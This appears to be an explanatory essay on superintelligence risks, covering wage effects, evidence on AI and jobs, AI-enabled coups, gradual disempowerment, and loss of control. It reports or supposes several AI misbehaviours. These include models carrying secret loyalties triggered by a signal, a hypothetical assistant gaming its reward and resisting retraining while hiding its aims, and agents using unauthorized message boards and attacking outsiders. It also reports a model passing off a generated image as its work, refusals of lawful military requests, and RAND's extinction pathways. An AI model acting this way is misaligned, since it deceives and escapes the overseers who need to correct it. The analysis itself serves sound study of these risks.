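Comparative advantage also means only that both sides can gain from a trade, not that the weaker side can live on what it earns. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a common comparison between people facing AGI and ants facing people. Some argue that AGI would trade with humans because it would have better uses for its time than doing their work. Perhaps it would, but it might pay them too little to live on.

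### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, using robots where necessary, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of hours people spend on it, Q is the computing devoted to it, and α is the computing needed to replace one hour of a person's work. Because the two terms are added, machines can do the work with no people at all, whereas a conventional lorry needs a driver.

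Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else expands. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

If computing kept growing, the machines' owners would have reason to automate even the bottlenecks that comparative advantage seems to leave to people. Suppose machines grew all the food and people delivered it. If computing kept doubling while the number of drivers stayed the same, food would rot in warehouses. The owners would do better to put some of their computing into deliveries.

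Once people and machines do the same work side by side, a worker is worth the computing she saves. Her wage settles at

W = A × C

where A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce, and C is the computing needed to replace an hour of her work at whichever of her tasks takes the most. If she asked for more, employers would use computing instead. People doing supplementary work that machines have left alone earn even less than this ceiling.

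Fortune (2026) drew a comforting lesson from the theory, that most of what people do isn't important enough to be worth automating. Restrepo does say that much of today's work "may never be automated". But in his model, people keep that work because so many are available to do it that replacing them would save too little in wages to be worthwhile. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although his conclusions do little to promote the company.

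### Forty dollars against two

Suppose an hour of bookkeeping costs $40 from a person and $2 from a machine that does it equally well. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour. If she can also tune pianos, and the computing needed to replace her as a tuner costs $15 an hour, she can earn up to $15 an hour tuning. Once machines can do every job she knows for $2 an hour, her wage falls to $2.

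Suppose the same thing happens throughout the economy. A hundred people each work for one hour, and the price of every product depends only on the cost of the work that goes into it. The machines first do work that would take people 900 hours, and later work that would take them 9,900.

| | Before the machines | Machines add 900 hours of work | Machines add 9,900 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
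| Hourly wage | $40 | $2 | $2 |
| Total output, in hours of work | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Total income | $4,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Labour's share of income | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Total income falls at first only because prices drop to a twentieth of what they were. The bookkeeper is no poorer, because everything that used to cost $40 now costs $2 and her wage buys as much as before. Meanwhile, output has risen a hundredfold, and the owners of the machines have received all the gain.

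Restrepo proves more generally that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If they weren't, some of the workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things as they used to and earn their old wages. The result applies to workers as a group, so a specialist who was well paid for a rare skill could still earn much less.

The proof also assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. Suppose the bookkeeper used to spend $10 of her $40 on rent. If data centres competed for the same land, her rent could stay at $10 while her wage fell to $2. A zone without AI would need land too. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own those resources as well as their labour. But the second point would do little to help tenants who own no land. Whether people could live on their wages would therefore depend heavily on the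 price of housing, food and energy.

### What could keep wages up

Wages can stay much higher while computing is scarce. If the chips that could do an hour of bookkeeping for $2 could instead do drug research worth $50, a firm would have to outbid the drug company to use them for bookkeeping. It would keep its $40-an-hour bookkeeper instead. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as predictions about a world with "abundant computing resources", and nobody knows how soon that world would arrive.

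Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 8 × 10^25 operations a second, about 80,000 times as many as the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would take about 16 years to match even that low estimate, and it would be nearly seven more before people supplied only 1 per cent of the combined total. But a machine needn't imitate a whole brain to do someone's job, so computing could become abundant much sooner.

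People may also prefer to deal with other people. Restrepo doubts that this would protect many jobs, because enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman medical system for a sick child because it wasn't human. Most wouldn't, but some customers are paying specifically for a human, as when spectators watch sprinters even though motorcycles are faster. If customers wouldn't accept a machine at any price, the ceiling on wages would disappear, and pay could rise as the owners of computing grew richer. Millions of former office workers might then compete for jobs as entertainers and waiters, which would push pay down again.

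Slow adoption would only delay the problem. A firm with ten bookkeepers, each working 2,000 hours a year, would save $760,000 a year by switching to the $2-an-hour machine, so it would have a strong reason to sort out the legal and technical difficulties. Still, a delay of 20 years would let many bookkeepers retire instead of losing their jobs.

Speed matters in Restrepo's model too. If computing is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise along the way. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery can suddenly cut some workers' pay. The evidence so far points towards gradual improvement. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI was improving broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps. That is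 good news for office workers, though steady improvement can still surprise employers when AI becomes good enough to use.

### Sharing the machines' income

Governments could also make up for low wages by redistributing income from computing. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. In the last column of the table, the machines generate $19,800 of income. A 10 per cent tax on that income would raise $1,980, or $19.80 for each of the hundred workers, nearly ten times their wage.

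So there would be plenty of money, but workers whom nobody needed might have little political influence with which to secure a share. Sharing the money across borders would be harder still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that investment in AI is heavily concentrated in a small number of countries and companies. An American tax on computing could support bookkeepers in the United States, but those in Bangladesh would have no claim on the revenue.

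Redistribution wouldn't replace the other things people get from work. Someone living comfortably on a share of the income from machines might still miss being needed. Restrepo's title refers to how the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but would barely be affected after AGI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can use data on current AI to test claims about job displacement today, but not claims about machines that do everything. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may get large pay rises that end when the last of those tasks is automated. High employment and good wages in 2026 therefore do not rule out workers becoming obsolete later.

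The best-known evidence of displacement comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In August 2026 they updated their study of payroll records from the American company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

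Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay didn't change in the same way. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because there is no obvious reason why a general slump would produce it.

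Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Employment trends in the occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Education also explains much of the gap. In one comparison, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrinks to 9 points after allowing for how many graduates work in each occupation, and to 8 after also allowing for interest rates and remote work, when it is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Education may be a rival explanation, or AI may be reducing employment most in occupations with many graduates, since language models are good at what people learn from textbooks.

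### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. A new analyst learns by sitting beside experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. AI and remote work each seemed to reduce early-career hiring when analysed separately. When the two were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

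The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring suggests that AI did not start it. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), finds that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work but finds no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

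However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled only for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, their 18-point gap fell only to 15. The gap has also kept widening into 2026, long after the shift to working from home. The two explanations may be connected, because remote work turned junior jobs into digital tasks that AI could take over, as Forked Lightning suggests. AI can't have started the decline, but it may well have added to it since.

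A weak economy may also have contributed to unemployment among young graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not responsible. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a slowdown could hurt both groups while AI made things worse for graduates.

### Firms and freelancers

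Firms that spend the most on AI do not seem to be cutting junior staff. The financial company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs followed more than 21,000 American firms from early 2021 to early 2026. Entry-level headcount at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But successful firms can afford both more software and more staff, and a firm that grows by using AI may take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs. The three economists NPR interviewed disagreed about how much AI was affecting jobs, though all expected a major shift.

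Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small part of total layoffs, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The figure may also be too high or too low, because some executives would rather blame AI than poor sales and others would rather not mention AI.

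AI has displaced some freelance work and increased demand for other kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found a sharp fall in demand for skills that AI could replace, such as translation, and a 24 per cent rise in demand for machine learning programming. The report also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect of AI on overall employment.

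### The Remote Labor Index

Employment figures show what firms have done with AI so far, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what AI could do. It uses 240 real freelance projects, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a professional delivered. A project counts as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The professionals took an average of 29 hours per project and charged an average of $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less.

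When the index launched in October 2025, the best system automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on 10 November with 41.3 per cent, nearly twice the score of the next model.

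Better equipment may account for some of the rise. By July the testers were giving each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticize its work. They were right to keep relying on human judges. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator when its actual 3D model was crude. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 17.9 per cent, but people gave it 6.3 per cent.

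The Center for AI Safety calculates that the best score on the index doubles every three months, and says that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But the index leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that its tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. For example, an AI that draws an excellent floor plan may be no help when the client changes her mind halfway through construction.

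The index also allows a rough check on Restrepo's wage ceiling. In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. It succeeded on about one in six, so each acceptable piece of work could have cost up to $950, well above the average professional price of $633. At November's success rate, the same budget would put that maximum at about $360. This is well below the average price but still above the $200 that a typical project costs, and the client would also have to pay someone to check which work was acceptable.

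## Would people lose their freedom and political power?

The Statement on Superintelligence lists losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, but neither the Statement nor Hardin's press release explains how these losses would happen. Other writers have described four ways they could. A government could use AI to watch and repress people with hardly any human help. A leader or company could seize power with AI systems that obey nobody else. A few firms could come to control the economy. Institutions could gradually stop serving people they no longer need.

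Until now, anyone who wanted to control a country has needed many police officers, soldiers, civil servants and other workers to cooperate. Those people could refuse, but their refusal might not matter if AI could do their jobs.

### Surveillance and repression

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. They still missed most of what people said, because listening to everyone would have taken far more staff than the country could spare.

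AI would remove most of the cost of mass surveillance. A government that wanted to read 5,000 words a day from each of 16 million people would need about 670,000 readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A language model that read a million words for 15 cents would do the same work for $12,000 a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could use widely available information to infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life", and that current civil liberties law did not anticipate this.

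Repression also requires people willing to carry it out. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that a government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it draws its police and soldiers, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits, and a government that could predict protests might stop them before they began.

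There is already good evidence that AI helps governments with surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology then helped to suppress protest. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media. One user wanted to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. There is much less evidence that a government could repress people without human help, since human police still make the arrests in China.

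### A seizure of power

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' reluctance.

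*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who controls a model's training, such as a company executive, could give it a secret loyalty that it would keep after the army adopted it. A small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

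Someone plotting a coup normally has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them may report him. If an army's 500,000 drones all run copies of one model, he could make them all obey him with a single change to the model's training. Auditors could look for such a change before the army bought the drones, but a well-hidden one might affect the drones' behavior only when the plotter gave a signal.

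Nobody is known to have tried this, and armies still depend on people. The most relevant evidence is what governments have asked of AI companies.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Claude was then the only AI authorized to handle classified information, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, and staff mainly used it to sort through intelligence.

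Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using an emergency law to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth declared it a "supply-chain risk". On 27 August a federal judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

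PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that in late September an appeals court upheld a related exclusion under a more broadly worded law. The court accepted that Claude's restrictions might stop it from doing a lawful task when commanders needed it done. According to the court record, Claude had refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence.

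These refusals are a crude equivalent of a soldier's discretion, and the Pentagon considered them a defect. That supports the worry that governments will prefer AI that always obeys. The Pentagon's objection doesn't show that anyone was planning mass surveillance or a coup, because it asked only for lawful uses and any army wants reliable software. Refusing to summarize a violent message also doesn't protect anyone's freedom.

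But the promise to act lawfully does little to protect people if the law is out of date. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) argues in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should protect Americans' privacy by law, rather than leave it to depend on contract talks between the military and an AI company. BGR notes that other companies were already trying to take over Claude's work. One company's refusal might therefore only delay the surveillance.

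### What solving alignment would change

Plotters need AI that obeys them to seize power in this way, whereas people would lose control to AI itself only if it didn't obey. Daniel Kokotajlo raised both fears in his statement of 8 September 2026. According to CBS News, he wrote that companies that did learn to control their AI would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

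Solving alignment would therefore remove the danger of a disobedient superintelligence, but could increase the danger of someone using an obedient one to seize power. Suppose whoever controls an obedient superintelligence has a one in five chance of seizing power with it. The table shows what happens if researchers raise the chance of making it obedient from 60 to 90 per cent.

| Outcome | 60% chance that the AI obeys | 90% chance that the AI obeys |
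|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the AI | 40% | 10% |
| Its controller seizes power | 12% | 18% |
| Either of these | 52% | 28% |

A seizure of power becomes 50 per cent more likely, but the total danger falls by almost half. The total would fall as long as the chance of a seizure was below 100 per cent, so even someone who thought dictatorship was as bad as losing control to AI should want alignment to succeed.

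Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such a system would refuse to arrest a president's opponents, though it would still do his paperwork. However, an AI that can overrule its owner might do so wrongly, and people who fear a loss of control want AI that its owners can easily correct. One compromise is an AI that may refuse to act but never resists being switched off or retrained. But anyone who can retrain the AI can also train it to stop refusing. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo wanted democratic processes to decide what values AI systems hold, which would at least take that choice away from a single owner.

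The two dangers can also occur together. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

### Whether an owner could keep the power

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that a superintelligence would absorb its owner's power instead of adding to it. He thinks meaningful control of a superintelligence would be essentially unattainable, even if it were perfectly aligned, because it would think too fast and in too much depth for people to follow. He defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

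He compares its owner to a chief executive who lives at a fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and explains that her staff would find well-meaning ways to work around her because they couldn't wait for her answers.

People can sometimes control organizations that act faster than they do. Shareholders meet once a year and voters choose a government every few years, but auditors, courts and rival parties keep watch in between. The owner of a superintelligence could have other AI systems audit it, but would then have to trust those systems. Aguirre accepts that people might keep control of AI systems with mathematically proven limits if they extended the systems' abilities gradually. He says this would require almost completely reversing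 current priorities.

If he is right, racing to superintelligence for power is self-defeating, because the winner would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". People could still face tyranny before then, since a government could use much weaker AI to watch its citizens and command armed drones. A dictator might be secure for years before anyone built a machine he couldn't control.

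### A few firms that own the economy

Businesses have always needed workers, who can strike, and customers, who can go elsewhere. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most work, the income would go mainly to the owners of the models and chips. A firm without employees would face no strikes, and a boycott by people with little money would hardly affect it.

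The owners of an AI firm could turn their wealth into political power. They could fund election campaigns, run the assistants through which people get their news, and supply systems the government depends on. If the firm ran the tax system, for example, a minister might find it hard to break the firm up. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that such concentration would probably reinforce itself.

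AI companies already spend heavily on politics. In 2025 backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and helping displaced workers. The companies' products could also increase their political influence. A LessWrong essay also called *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI was more persuasive than expert canvassers.

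But the Pentagon dispute suggests that the state is still much stronger than the firms. The government cut off one of the leading AI companies, which then had to go to court. No company has held the lead in AI for long, although a handful of firms with shared interests could dominate the economy even if none of them wins the race.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose political power even without a dictator or a disobedient AI, through what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. An educated workforce made a country richer, and a willing army made it safer. If machines did the work and fought the wars, and taxes on AI profits funded the government, it would have much less reason to look after its citizens.

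People could lose political power without anyone planning it. A country that kept people in its ministries and army might fall behind rivals that used AI, so each government would hand a little more of this work to AI. Politicians might even come to rely on AI to explain existing law. Citizens might be richer than ever but have less and less say in how they were governed. In the worst case, AI firms would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

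Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. A ruler with oil doesn't need to tax people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that rights are safer if people secure them before the money arrives. Pensioners are another counterexample, because most no longer work or fight, yet governments court them. But pensioners live alongside workers who expect to grow old, and nobody knows how well a government that needed no workers would treat them.

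The theory is also a reason to doubt the usual remedy for low wages, a state income paid for by taxing AI. If people lived on that income, the government would gain economic power over them, and a protester might fear losing her next payment. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would make people less dependent on these payments, although a government could still confiscate the shares.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power, since people who were losing their incomes might vote to slow AI down while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this loss of power.

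There is little direct evidence of this mechanism so far. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised contracts free of corruption. Rama remained responsible for the system, so the appointment shows the appeal of replacing officials more than any real loss of power. Governments everywhere still depend on human workers, so the mechanism remains a prediction about what would happen if human labour became obsolete.

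### Whether a ban would threaten freedom

Some people fear the measures needed to prevent superintelligence more than superintelligence itself. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, warned that constant talk of catastrophe could bring a world government to power. There is a serious argument for this fear. If one hidden superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban that caught 99 per cent of offenders would not be enough. The authorities would need to be able to search any building in any country for as long as anyone knew how to build a superintelligence.

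In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends recordings to the authorities for checking. He thought something similar might be the only protection if a single person could easily destroy civilization, though he did not recommend the tag.

A ban wouldn't require anything like this at first. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 operations for training a model. A good home graphics card performs about 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would take more than 300,000 years to reach the cap. Inspectors could leave homes and small businesses alone and watch only large data centres and the factories that supply their chips. They would check how operators used the chips, without needing to read anyone's conversations. Kokotajlo likewise told 80,000 Hours that countries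 could enforce an agreement by checking hardware.

This reply gets weaker as training takes less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, in 20 years the same graphics card could take less than four months to train a model that needs 10^27 operations today. A government would then have to either end the ban or monitor people's homes.

Even without home searches, the power to license AI is dangerous, because an administration that had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism could use a licence in the same way. Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Only models above a threshold of computing power would need testing, outside evaluators could do it, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The two rulings on Anthropic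 show why precise wording matters. The government lost under a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries but won under one that covered disruption by "any person".

### If an authoritarian state won

Others think the greatest threat to freedom is an authoritarian state winning the race. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei named four tools in a January 2026 essay that such a state could use against its people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, years of personalized propaganda and AI advisers on strategy. China's government lacks the independent courts and free press that restrain leaders in democracies. If it gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could extend its methods to people abroad, who could not vote it out.

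This is a strong reason to care who leads, provided the leader can control the AI and the lead is decisive, but a weaker reason to remove safeguards at home. A government that put its best researchers and chips into one secret project to beat China would also give a few people sole access to the most powerful AI. Davidson and his co-authors describe such access as one of the conditions for a coup.

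Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He has since proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. But a drone that needs an officer's approval is slower than one that doesn't, and a government that thought it was losing a war would be tempted to drop the requirement.

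## Could superintelligence escape control and cause human extinction?

A rule that a drone must wait for an officer's approval works only if the drone follows it. The most serious fear in the Statement on Superintelligence is that people would permanently lose control of a machine far more capable than they are, and that everyone would die.

The argument for this fear has six steps:

1. Someone builds an AI system far more capable than people.
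2. Its makers do not know what goals it has learned.
3. Whatever those goals are, gaining resources and staying switched on would help it to achieve them.
4. It is capable enough to do both, even if people resist.
5. People cannot correct it afterwards.
6. Everyone dies, possibly as a side effect.

People who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion mostly reject the first step of the argument or expect it to happen much later. The rest of the argument is about what would happen once such a system existed.

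### What training leaves open

Engineers train a modern AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They do not write a goal into it, and the score does not depend on why the system acted as it did. Suppose a travel company trains an assistant called Porter and rewards it whenever a customer gives a trip five stars. Porter might learn the goal of providing good trips or the goal of getting stars. Both goals lead to the same bookings until Porter finds a way to award itself the stars.

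The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) points out that a system could choose harmful means even if its goal is exactly what its makers intended. For example, Porter could get a family the last four seats on a flight by cancelling someone else's booking.

So far, training has worked better than this suggests. Language models learn a good deal of ordinary morality from their training text, and today's assistants mostly do what people ask. If Porter started awarding itself stars, the company could notice and retrain it. But Porter's record with bookings would be weak evidence of what it would do if it ran the airline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence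 Could Kill Humans*.

### Why most goals favour resources and survival

A system that someone has switched off can do little to achieve its goal, whether that goal is curing cancer or collecting stamps. Systems with very different goals would therefore have reason to seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Suppose a system could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off. If each situation is equally likely to suit its goal best, then nine times out of ten the system does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for perfectly rational agents in simplified worlds.

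But training does not pick goals at random, since a company would try to produce a system that accepts being switched off and would retrain one that didn't. Many goals also have limits. An assistant that has to book a flight by noon does not need a power station, and most people could do more with a billion dollars but never rob a bank to get it.

This objection is strongest for short, simple tasks, but companies are now training systems to work for days without giving up. Outside investigators called the main model in the Hugging Face attack a "highly-persistent internal model". The longer and harder the task, the more a system could gain from extra computing power and from not being interrupted.

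### Whether it could win

Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence could copy itself, so AI systems could far outnumber people as well as being more capable. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a superintelligence could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", design viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks.

People who expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with humans often compare it to a chess program. A beginner playing the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. However, both sides in chess start with the same pieces. If the program started without its queen and rooks, a decent club player could beat it. A superintelligence might start without factories, soldiers or legal rights, and it would face governments with capable AI systems of their own.

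How much power a superintelligence started with would depend largely on what people had already let it control. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. A system that already ran the power grid and the army's drones would have most of the means it needed to act against people.

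### Whether people could correct it

If Porter expected the company to retrain it to stop caring about stars, it would have a reason to prevent the retraining, because it would get fewer stars afterwards. A more capable system might hide its aims until it had copies on computers that nobody was watching. By then, switching it off might also be too disruptive if hospitals and banks depended on it.

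The usual reply is that smaller failures would come first and people would learn from them. This partly happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their systems attacked outsiders. But people were slow to notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. The attack on Hugging Face came in July.

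One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, now sees a meaningful risk of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neither statement shows that the next failure would be irreversible, but people would have fewer chances to learn from failures if a system were capable enough to hide them.

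### Losing control without dying out

People could permanently lose control to a superintelligence without going extinct. Gorillas have survived so far, but their future depends on what people decide about forests and mines. A superintelligence might treat people similarly, or even keep them very comfortable. Many people would consider this permanent disempowerment a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

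A superintelligence could also cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Sailors who reached Mauritius unintentionally wiped out the dodo by clearing its forests and bringing rats and pigs that ate its eggs. Machines running an industry on nuclear fusion could similarly wipe out people by overheating the Earth. People today use about 20 trillion watts. If the machines started at that level and doubled their power use every year, after 13 years they would release about 160,000 trillion watts of heat. The Earth absorbs only about 120,000 trillion watts from the Sun, so the surface would become far too hot for people.

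Some critics reply that a superintelligence able to build in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth and its people alone, because less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that a billionaire doesn't hand a stranger $77 just because it is a tiny part of his fortune. Yudkowsky is right that the machine would still need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. But a slight concern for people would be reason enough, and training on human writing and human approval might well produce that much.

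Extinction therefore has to be less likely than loss of control, unless losing control makes death certain.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they considered three weapons.

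Nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, they would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the dust from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were more dangerous, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

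Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely hard for an AI but not impossible. It would have to set itself that goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running once there was nobody left to maintain it.

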